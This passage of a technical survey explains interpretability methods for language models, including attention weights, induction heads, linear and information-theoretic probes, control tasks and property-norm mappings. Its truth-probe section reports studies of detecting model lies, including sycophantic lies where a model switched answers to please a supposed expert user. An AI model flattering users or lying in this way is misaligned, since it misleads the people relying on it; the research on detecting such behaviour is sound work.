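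*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argued that the proof does not account for how a head generates its weights from queries and keys, which limits the weights it can produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made much the same objection. In any case, anyone with access to the model can read the actual weights. The proof shows that some of the detail in them may make no difference to the output.

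### Weight and contribution

The clearest progress since 2019 has been on the influence assumption. Clark and colleagues had already found that in layers six to ten of BERT, more than half of all the attention went to the separator token that the input format puts after each passage. Changing that attention had little effect on BERT's predictions. They guessed that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply. For instance, the head that links direct objects to verbs mostly attended to the separator from words that weren't nouns.

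In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured both the attention weight and the length of each value vector after the head's final transformation. For the separator token, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to go with short vectors and the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06).

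Newer models do something similar with the first token of a text, which researchers call an attention sink. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that in five open models, the sink's value vector is typically a third to a tenth as long as others in the same head.

Direction matters too, since two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine all three factors into one number, in which $\tilde{v}_j$ is the value vector after the head's final transformation:

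$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \, \frac{\lVert \tilde{v}_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \, \cos(o_i, \tilde{v}_j)$$

These contributions add up to 1, and a token that works against the output has a negative contribution. If the vectors in the worked example are already in their final form, "dog" contributes 0.975, "Labradoodle" 0.014 and the full stop 0.011.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure and three others by blanking out the value vectors of tokens that each measure ranked as important or unimportant. They recorded how much worse four models with seven or eight billion parameters became at predicting text. Raw attention weights were the worst of the four measures at identifying which tokens mattered, even though the test did not blank out the attention sinks.

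The same pattern of weights can also have different effects in different models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined models that process both images and text. In most of them, a few sinks in the image received 29% to 77% of the attention within it but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output, measured by vector length. In Gemma-4, the sinks' value vectors were of ordinary size and the same pattern did affect the output. The weights alone would not show this difference. The influence assumption is therefore false as a general rule, but researchers can check whether it holds for a particular head.

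### Whether a position still stands for its word

Abdelhalim and colleagues tested the continuity assumption by tracing vectors through the layers. They report that by the middle layers, each vector had become a mixture of several positions and pointed in a substantially different direction from the token's original embedding. When they shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, the attention maps still looked linguistically structured.

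They give no figures for this and don't report how far the vectors had turned, how they judged that a map looked linguistic, or which models they tested, apart from one illustration with BERT. The maps may also simply reflect token position. Clark and colleagues found heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and such a head would produce the same tidy lines for a shuffled sentence. The experiment is a good reason not to judge maps by eye, but it is much weaker evidence against scores on labelled sentences, which fell sharply when Clark and colleagues randomised the network.

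A vector can also change direction through mixing and still encode its original token, so mixing alone doesn't show that this information is lost. Brunner and colleagues measured how sensitive each vector in BERT is to each input token. The token at a vector's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total sensitivity after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. Yet a linear map could identify 93% of the tokens from the last layer's vectors. The task was made easier by limiting the choice to tokens in the same input, which had 58 on average.

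In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, barring coincidences with probability zero, two different prompts never produce the same vector at the last position of a model that predicts the next token, so the vector loses no information about the prompt. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the activations of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, without error.

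This gives the continuity assumption only limited support. If the vector at "dog" determines the whole text up to that point, then "Labradoodle", earlier in the sentence, can be recovered from it just as surely as "dog" can. Being able to recover a word from a vector therefore can't show that the vector stands for that word rather than another word in the text.

The assumption may be false for words that a tokenizer splits into pieces. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on two Llama models to identify the current token and its neighbours. At the last piece of a split word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell sharply within the early layers. They think that the model overwrites the pieces as it forms a representation of the whole word or name. "Labradoodle" is rare enough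 that many tokenizers will split it. If so, the vector at its last piece may soon represent the breed instead of the fragment, which is what the analyst wanted.

### Induction heads

Some of the best-understood attention heads work only because positions mix. An induction head continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a story mentions Rufus Applewhite, and some pages later the text reaches "Rufus" again. If each name is one token, two heads in different layers can produce "Applewhite" like this:

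1. A head in an earlier layer attends from every token to the one before it and copies information about that token. The vector at "Applewhite" now carries the information that "Rufus" came just before.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, is at the second "Rufus". Its query matches positions where the preceding token was "Rufus", so it attends to "Applewhite". The value vector that it copies from there makes "Applewhite" more likely as the next token.

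The induction head attends from "Rufus" to "Applewhite" because it matches the information about "Rufus" that the earlier head left at the next position. It produces the same kind of link in a repeated string of random tokens. An analyst who looked only at the head's map would see a strong line between the two names and might wrongly conclude that the head stores which surnames go with which first names.

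Researchers at Anthropic described induction heads in 2021. The following year they removed these heads from small models, which then became much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational. The attention pattern is part of this explanation, but the explanation also needed an account of what the keys match and what the values copy, and interventions to confirm it.

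The "Labradoodle" head would need the same tests. A researcher could first compare the head's attention in "my dog, a Labradoodle" and "the dog chased the Labradoodle", and check whether it also attends to "leash". If the head still seemed to track kinds, the researcher could then replace the value vector it copies from "dog" with one from "cat" and see whether the model predicts that the Labradoodle purrs.

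## What a successful probe shows

Attention weights connect pairs of positions, but many of the properties researchers look for belong to a single word or a whole sentence, such as whether "raven" is a noun or whether "The city of Paris is in France" is true. Researchers usually look for such properties with probes. A probe gets a score, so nobody has to judge by eye whether a pattern looks meaningful. But the score depends on the probe and the dataset as well as the model, and separating their effects takes some work.

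### How a linear probe works

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. They followed the usual steps:

1. They took 1,594 statements about cities, half of them true. A true statement has the label 1 and a false one the label 0.
2. They ran each statement through a language model and saved the activations at one layer, at the final full stop. These models pass information only forwards through a text, so the last position can draw on the whole statement.
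3. They trained the probe on 1,116 of the statements, adjusting its parameters to bring its outputs as close to the labels as possible.
4. They tested the probe on the other 478 statements.

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation vector, which means 4,096 weights for their main model, Llama-3.1-8B. Given an activation vector $x$, weights $w$ and a constant $b$, the probe computes a score and turns it into a probability:

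$$s = w \cdot x + b \qquad P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Suppose activation vectors had only two numbers and training produced $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$. If the activation for "The city of Paris is in France" is $(1.2, 0.4)$, the score is $2.4 - 0.4 - 0.5 = 1.5$, which gives a probability of 0.82. If "The city of Paris is in Japan" has the activation $(0.3, 0.9)$, the score is −0.8 and the probability is 0.31. The probe classifies both statements correctly. The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far each activation lies along it. If the direction separates true statements from false ones, researchers call it a truth direction.

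Many papers report AUROC instead of accuracy. For a truth probe, AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, a perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gets 0.

### Information that was already in the sentence

People often describe probing as a way to measure how much information activations contain about a property. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took this description literally and showed that it leads to a problem.

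Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty about a property $X$ is its entropy, $H(X)$. The mutual information between $X$ and some evidence $Y$ is the amount by which knowing $Y$ reduces that uncertainty:

$$H(X) = -\sum_{x} p(x) \log_2 p(x) \qquad I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

In an imaginary language with four equally common words, "raven" is always a noun, "eat" is always a verb, and "love" and "walk" are each nouns half the time and verbs the other half. If $X$ is the part of speech and $Y$ is the word, the uncertainty $H(X)$ is 1 bit, because half of all words in use are nouns. Knowing that the word is "raven" or "eat" leaves no uncertainty, while knowing that it is "love" or "walk" leaves the full bit. On average, $H(X \mid Y)$ is 0.5 bits, so the word provides 0.5 bits of information about the part of speech. The whole sentence removes all the uncertainty, so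 it provides 1 bit.

The data-processing inequality is a theorem that processing can't add information. For any function $f$,

$$I(X; f(Y)) \le I(X;Y)$$

A language model computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about parts of speech, or any other linguistic property, than the sentence does. If the sentence can be recovered from the activations, they contain exactly as much. Pimentel and colleagues assume that it can, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved something very similar for models that predict the next token. Under this assumption, researchers with a perfect probe would learn something about English but nothing about the model.

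Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show that this matters in practice. They trained the best probes they could on a multilingual version of BERT and on fastText's fixed word vectors, and compared how much each reduced the uncertainty about a word's part of speech. BERT reduced it more in only five of the eleven languages tested. In English, the uncertainty fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 given the fastText vector and 0.23 given BERT's activation. In Turkish, it fell to 0.23 bits given fastText but only to 0.36 given BERT. If BERT's activations determine the word, they can't contain less information than a fixed vector for that word. The Turkish probe failed to extract all of it from about 38,000 training examples.

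A probe's score must therefore measure how easily a probe can extract the information, not whether the information is present. Pimentel and colleagues accept that many researchers probably meant this, but point out that nobody had properly defined ease of extraction.

### Measuring ease of extraction

The obvious remedy is to limit what the probe can do. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain why with the example of an encrypted document. The encrypted version and the original have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but the original is far more useful to anyone else. They conclude that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure.

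They use a replacement called usable information. It starts with a family of probes $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes, and asks how much uncertainty is left about $X$ when the best probe in the family predicts it from the activations $A$:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid A) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f_A(X)\right] \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(A \to X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid A)$$

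Here $f_A(X)$ is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information. If it contains only linear functions, the encrypted document may provide almost none. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next, because a layer can make a property easier to read.

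The result now depends on the choice of probe family $\mathcal{V}$, and no choice is neutral. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the model stores the property. A linear family is a natural first choice, since later layers begin by applying linear maps to the same vectors. But those layers then apply non-linear operations, so they might still be able to use a property that a linear probe misses.

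In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how easily labels can be predicted from activations by the length of a message. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can describe a probe and then correct its errors. The message is short if a simple probe predicts the labels well, and longer if the probe has to be complicated. A probe that memorises its training data can have high accuracy, but it won't make the message short. Measuring message length therefore makes the exact design of the probe less important, although researchers still have to choose a family of probes to search.

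Both measures still need a baseline, because a probe can often work out a word's part of speech from the word alone. The usual practice is to subtract the score of a probe given only fixed word vectors, but this can hide information the model has added. In the tiny language, suppose that an activation shows whether "love" or "walk" is a noun in its sentence, but is blank for "raven" and "eat". The activation and the word each provide 0.5 bits about the part of speech on their own, so subtraction gives zero, even though the activation supplies exactly the information that the word lacks.

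Hewitt and colleagues solve this with conditional probing. They train one probe on the baseline $B$ together with the activations and another on the baseline with zeros in their place:

$$\text{Perf}([B; A]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

In the example, the combination leaves no uncertainty and the baseline leaves 0.5 bits, so conditional probing credits the activation with 0.5 bits. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, ordinary subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information faded in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the word embeddings faded, while information from context persisted into those layers.

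### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, earlier proposed a more direct check on whether a probe learns the task itself. They assigned every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. "Raven" might always count as a verb and "the" as an adjective. No language model has learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word from its activation and memorising its label. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the arbitrary labels.

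Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that came shortly before BERT. One task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, and another was to find the word that a given word depends on grammatically. The second task used a bilinear probe, which extends a linear probe to pairs of words. Its control task gave each word an arbitrary rule, such as always pointing to the first word of the sentence.

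| Task | Probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Grammatical dependence | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependence | Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

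For parts of speech, the larger network gained 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real labels and more than 21 points on the arbitrary ones. It could do well on both because most of the words in the test sentences also appeared in training. A probe that can identify a word and look up its label will get most arbitrary labels right, and most real ones too, since most words nearly always have the same part of speech. A score of 97.3% is therefore weak evidence that ELMo has organised words into nouns and verbs, unless the probe does much worse on arbitrary labels.

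Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They also note that the most accurate probes for grammatical dependence were the less selective ones, so a researcher who insisted on selectivity would miss some of the structure. Hewitt and Liang agree that a more complex probe can be the better choice for finding that structure. Selectivity indicates roughly how much of a probe's score could come from memorised words.

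Selectivity also depends on the activations being probed. The linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, probably because words are harder to identify from the second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses a learned prompt to get labels from the language model itself, without a separate classifier. This method reached 74.48% on arbitrary parts of speech, only about 20 points below its real score, which would make it the least selective method in the study. Other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. Judging a probe by its selectivity assumes that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, but a language model's own activations make some random labels easier to learn than others.

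A control also rules out only the shortcut it is designed to test for. With Hewitt and Liang's control, high selectivity means that the probe didn't get its score by memorising a label for each word, but it could still have relied on something else that correlates with the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

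Researchers have to work out which shortcuts their data allow a probe to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into a run without that reasoning. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and retrained the probes. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another, so they were detecting more than position.

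### Comparison with untrained models

Another control keeps the real labels and changes the model. Clark and colleagues randomised BERT, and Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's context-independent word vectors through an untrained recurrent network.

A linear probe on this untrained network reached 96.3% accuracy for parts of speech, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. Almost all of ELMo's accuracy was therefore available without any training on how words combine. The gap was larger for grammatical dependence, at about 80% for the untrained network and 90% for ELMo's first layer, so training clearly made this information easier to extract.

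The comparison can also understate what a trained layer encodes about parts of speech. A more powerful probe scored 97.0% for parts of speech on ELMo's second layer and 97.1% on the untrained network. But selectivity was 8.8 on the second layer and 1.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied much more on recognising individual words in the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang recommend using both controls, since each can reveal something the other misses.

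### Probing for truth

A probe for truth seems to get much closer to what a model knows than a probe for parts of speech does. It also has the advantage that it can be tested on facts its training labels don't reveal. If the probe never sees a statement about Tripoli in training, it can't learn from its labels that Tripoli is in Libya. When it correctly classifies "Tripoli is a city in Libya", some information about Tripoli probably came from the language model.

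In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network on a model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. They expected the network to succeed because they thought a model needs some record of whether a statement is true to predict what follows. For instance, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is more likely to go on to correct a misconception.

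The classifiers' average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, where chance is about 50%. The same kind of classifier trained on BERT's vectors for the sentences reached only 54%, so the wording of the statements carried little information about whether they were true. OPT was also about 54% accurate when given a few examples and asked directly whether statements were true. But the classifiers' accuracy for OPT varied by topic, from 81% for cities to 61% for animals.

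Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifier for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested it on scientific facts and their negations, changing statements like "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy was between 81% and 83% on the original facts, depending on the layer, but fell to between 37% and 41% on the negated ones, which is worse than guessing.

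They then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%, even though the training data now included the positive version of every test statement. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in simple statements. That feature was not truth itself, but it must have been affected by negation to some degree, because the accuracy of a probe that ignored the word "not" would have fallen from about 82% to 18%.

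In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) concluded more optimistically that large enough language models represent truth linearly. They used simple, unambiguous statements and mass-mean probing, which subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The resulting direction worked about as well across datasets as directions found by other methods. They also made a model treat false statements as true by intervening along truth directions, which is evidence that the model uses these directions. A probe alone can't provide such evidence.

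Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for the failure on negated statements. In their account, activations separate true from false along two directions at once. One is general and works the same way for all statements. The other depends on polarity, which means that it reverses when a statement contains a negation. A simplified example with one number for each direction shows what happens:

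| Statement | General | Polarity-dependent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a mass-mean probe is trained only on the statements without "not". The difference between the true and false statements then lies along $(1, 2)$, and using this as $w$ gives the scores in the last column. The probe classifies both training statements correctly and both negated statements incorrectly. Training on all four statements cancels the polarity-dependent numbers and leaves the general direction, $(1, 0)$, which classifies every statement correctly. In this example, the polarity-dependent number is positive whenever the statement mentions Paris and France together. A probe that relied on it would be detecting that the two names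 belong together, whatever the sentence claimed about them.

Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in several models. Their classifier correctly labelled 94% of simple statements. According to their conference slides, it was almost as accurate, at 93.8%, in detecting lies that a model told in 52 more realistic scenarios. The failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found therefore shows that a probe trained on a narrow set of statements may not find a general truth direction, not that models lack one.

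### Do truth probes generalise?

Poulis and colleagues found that probe results change with the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on simple statements about cities was almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that it almost always ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. By the middle layers, it handled both kinds well. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the polarity-dependent and general directions accounted for about equal shares of the variation related to truth, but the general direction dominated in later layers. The two-direction picture may therefore describe a stage in the model's processing more than a fixed way of storing truth.

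Even in later layers, the probes had limits. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. On this task, a probe trained on the same kind of statement reached an AUROC of 0.82, but a probe trained on a two-city version reached only 0.57. Probes for arithmetic also transferred badly to sums with more steps. Longer problems make longer sentences, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Poulis and colleagues also found that putting "Is the following correct?" before simple facts made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question.

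Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, looked at more superficial changes, such as typos and paraphrases. They found that truth became harder to decode as statements looked less like ordinary text, even though the facts stayed the same. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise the basic set-up and propose probes with more than two classes. A probe limited to "true" and "false" has to assign one of those labels even to statements about which the model may have no information.

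Results for larger models are more encouraging, with some exceptions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on five types of truth, including facts about the world, logical inferences and facts within fiction. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others, but they failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Ying and colleagues collected these lies by telling the model that an expert user preferred a different answer and keeping the cases where it switched.

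The probes did no better when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. In this test, the researchers counted true statements as lies because such statements went against what the user expected. A probe that tracked literal truth should have scored close to 0, and one that tracked whether the model met the user's expectations should have scored close to 1. The probes scored near 0.5, so it isn't clear what they were detecting.

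Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on each of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones, and that probes trained on only one dataset can miss it. But they tested the combined probe only on kinds of lies that were in its training data, so its success doesn't show that it would detect a new kind. They acknowledge that the general direction might be a sum of several narrow ones.

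Better labels can also help. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) studied a model's own answers to trivia questions. A probe can often guess whether such an answer is correct from its length or style, so they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right. Each word followed half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so neither the answer's length nor the added word could predict the label by itself.

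For Gemma-2-2b, an ordinary probe scored slightly higher than the new probe on the dataset used for training, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.76. On two other datasets, the new probe scored 0.74 and 0.65, compared with 0.65 and 0.54 for the ordinary one. Across three models and two unfamiliar datasets, the new probe scored higher in five of six comparisons. This would be expected if ordinary probes rely partly on quirks of the training data.

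But the control is less complete than Bhandari and colleagues suggest. If correct answers tended to be short, a probe that can combine two features could beat chance by detecting short answers followed by "True" and long answers followed by "False", without any information about correctness. The probes that transferred best were small neural networks, which can learn such combinations. The two kinds of probe also read activations at different positions, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement.

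### What a controlled result supports

These experiments support the narrow claim that, in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe trained on simple statements about cities can separate true statements from false ones, including statements that contain "not". This claim specifies where the information is, how simple a probe can extract it and which data the result covers. With suitable controls for memorisation and surface cues, such a result supports premises 1 and 2 of the argument for understanding. The broader claim that the model knows what is true would also cover counting, flattery and role-play, where probes have done much worse.

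A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. Poulis and colleagues note that their models might encode the truth of harder statements non-linearly or across several positions, where their probes couldn't find it. A low score can count against a particular hypothesis about how a model stores a property, but it can't show that the model lacks the information.

A successful probe also does not settle whether premise 3 is true. Ying and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses truth directions by adding them to its activations while it answered factual questions. Most of the narrow directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones. The general direction, which separated true from false across all their datasets, slightly reduced that preference.

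## Mapping word embeddings to human-described properties

Property inference can predict thousands of properties for a single word, while a truth probe predicts one label for a whole statement. For "raven", the output can resemble a dictionary entry, listing that it is a bird, is black and has wings. Herasimchyk and colleagues tested whether good predictions of this kind show that a language model's embeddings contain the properties, and concluded that the predictions do not show this. Their experiments support part of that conclusion, but some of their results are evidence against the rest.

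### Where the properties come from

For the McRae norms, psychologists asked about 725 people to list properties of the 541 nouns. Thirty people described each noun, and the psychologists kept the properties that at least five of the thirty mentioned. In *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013) used a similar procedure in Britain. For "turtle", 23 people wrote that it has a shell, 18 that it swims and 10 that it is a reptile.

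The result is a large table with a row for each noun and a column for each property. The McRae table has 2,526 columns, but the average noun has 13.4 properties, so more than 99% of the cells are zero. The Buchanan norms, also mostly zeros, cover 3,981 properties and 4,436 words, including verbs and adjectives. The Binder norms, from *Toward a brain based componential semantic representation* (2016), have almost no empty cells. People rated 534 words from 0 to 6 on 65 dimensions such as "taste" and "bright". Three of the dimensions didn't apply to every word, so Herasimchyk and colleagues left them out and used the other 62.

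A noun can have a property even if the McRae table gives it a zero. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, point out that the table lists "has teeth" for "tiger" but not for "cat". Kremer and Baroni (2010), in *A Set of Semantic Norms for German and Italian*, explain that people leave out whatever is hard to put into words, such as the exact way an animal moves, and favour properties that distinguish one thing from others. They also noticed that the McRae norms treat "carnivore" as a category and "eats meat" as a behaviour, although the two seem to mean the same. If the norms list an animal as a carnivore and a program predicts that it eats meat, the program gets no credit.

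### How the mapping works

Herasimchyk and colleagues followed the set-up used by Chersoni and colleagues and in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023). They took each word's embedding from BERT's input layer (layer 0). If the tokenizer split a word, they averaged the embeddings of its pieces. They then trained a map from each embedding's 768 numbers to the word's row in the norms.

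Their main method, partial least squares regression, first compresses the embedding and then expands it. For the McRae norms, the map has the form

$$\hat{y} = x A B + b$$

where $x$ is the embedding, $A$ reduces it to 25 numbers, and $B$ turns those into a score for each of the 2,526 properties. The constant $b$ holds each property's average. Mathematicians call this a low-rank map. One of the 25 numbers might be high for animals and raise the scores of "has legs", "has eyes" and "eats" together. The map can't adjust every property separately, because 25 numbers have to carry everything it passes on about a word.

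Earlier researchers often used between 50 and 300 numbers instead. Herasimchyk and colleagues found that maps of that size mostly memorised their training words. They also tried a similar map, a small neural network with 25 hidden units, which did about as well as the regression. In every experiment, they split the words into ten groups, trained the map on nine and tested it on the tenth.

### Scoring the predictions

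For the McRae and Buchanan norms, the researchers took the ten properties with the highest predicted scores and compared them with the word's real list. Suppose people listed 13 properties for "raven" and three of them are in the top ten. Precision, the share of the guesses that are right, is 3/10. Recall, the share of the real properties that the guesses include, is 3/13. F1@10 combines the two:

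$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 3}{10 + 13} \approx 0.26$$

An F1@10 of 0.25 on the McRae norms means about three of the top ten guessed properties are correct, since ten correct guesses would score 20/23, or 0.87.

F1@10 makes no sense for the Binder norms, where every word has a rating on each of the 62 dimensions. The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation instead, which compares the predicted order of the ratings with the real one. Suppose the real order for "sun" is bright, temperature, sound, taste, and the map swaps the first two. If $d$ is the difference between a dimension's two ranks and $n$ is the number of dimensions, then

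$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated orders score about 0.

BERT's embeddings scored 0.25 on the McRae norms, 0.18 on the Buchanan norms and 0.74 on the Binder norms. Herasimchyk and colleagues then changed the map's prediction target or its input.

| The map predicts | From | McRae (F1@10) | Buchanan (F1@10) | Binder (ρ) |
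|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real properties | BERT | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real properties | The same properties | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Shuffled properties | BERT | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Shuffled properties | The same shuffled properties | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| A random number in every cell | BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Real properties with random hypernyms | BERT | 0.23 | – | – |
| Differences in word length | BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
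| Differences in word length | The same differences | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

They conclude that the results are "predominantly determined by an algorithmic upper bound" and not by meaning in the embeddings. They base this on the second row, where the map scored only 0.27 at predicting a noun's complete list of properties, even though its input was that same list.

### Why the ceiling is so low

Herasimchyk and colleagues mainly blame rare properties. In the McRae norms, 67% of the properties belong to only one noun. Devereux and colleagues give the example of "dandelion", the only flower in the set and so the only noun with the property "is a flower". If "dandelion" is a test word, no training word has that property, so the map can't learn to predict it.

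This explanation is weaker than it seems. About 1,692 properties belong to only one noun. Each contributes one entry, so together they make up 23% of the 7,259 entries in the norms. The average noun still has about ten properties that also belong to other nouns. A map that found all of them would fill the top ten with correct answers and score over 0.8.

The low rank seems to matter more. At rank 25, the map from BERT scored only 0.33 even on its training words. At rank 300, it scored 0.79 on the training words but 0.24 on new ones, because it used the extra capacity to memorise the training words. A low-rank map can't reproduce the lists, and 541 nouns are too few to train a higher-rank one well.

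The ceiling therefore depends on the size of the map. Herasimchyk and colleagues don't report a ceiling for 300 numbers, but it would probably be much higher than 0.27, since a larger map could copy more of its input. BERT's score of 0.24 at that size would then look less impressive than 0.25 out of 0.27. The 0.27 is also just the score that one very informative input achieved with this method, not a strict limit for other inputs.

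### What a score near the ceiling means

A score of 0.25 can mean that BERT's embeddings hold most of what a map of this size can recover, if the ceiling for such a map is only 0.27. The score for shuffled properties gives a rough zero point. From there, BERT's score covers 88% of the distance to the ceiling on the McRae norms, 75% on the Buchanan norms and 73% on the Binder norms.

A low ceiling also can't produce a good score by itself. The shuffled properties had a low ceiling too, and BERT scored much worse on them.

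BERT scored higher on the McRae norms than on the Buchanan norms, but the two sets of norms also have different ceilings, so the raw scores don't show which set of properties its embeddings capture better. Herasimchyk and colleagues rightly warn against this comparison. *Where meaning lives* (2026) tests language models for ratings such as concreteness and the age at which people learn a word. It avoids part of the problem by using nearly the same 9,966 words for all the ratings it compares.

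### Shuffled properties

For the shuffled norms, the researchers gave each noun random properties but kept the number the same. BERT's embeddings can't contain these random lists, yet the map scored 0.10. Abdelhalim and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, reused its code and data in 2026. Their table gives 0.10 for shuffled properties and 0.25 for real ones, and on the Buchanan norms, the shuffled score is a third of the real one. They nevertheless wrote that shuffled data "reached nearly the same scores" as real data.

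The score of 0.10 with shuffled lists means slightly more than one correct property in ten guesses. If the shuffling had made all 2,526 properties equally likely, ten guesses would include one of a noun's 13 properties for only about one noun in 19, and the score would be below 0.01. The shuffled lists therefore probably kept some properties much more common than others. A map can then score fairly well by listing the most common properties for every noun, whatever its embedding. Putting a random number in every cell makes no property more common than the rest, which would explain why the score fell to 0.01.

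If so, the shuffled score is a baseline to subtract, like the score on arbitrary labels in a control task for probes. Subtracting it leaves 0.15 on the McRae norms, 0.12 on the Buchanan norms and 0.44 on the Binder norms. These gains come from the relation between embeddings and properties, but they don't show which properties are responsible.

Oneata and colleagues used a better design for investigating individual properties. They merged near-synonyms among the McRae properties, kept the 278 that applied to at least five nouns, and used GPT-4o to label which of 1,854 kinds of object have each one. This fills in properties that people left out, such as cats having teeth. They trained a separate linear probe for each property, then subtracted the score that a probe could get from the property's frequency alone. On a scale of 100, the resulting scores averaged 49.8 for Gemma, a language model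 with two billion parameters, and 39.1 for GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. An image encoder with random, untrained weights averaged 15.4.

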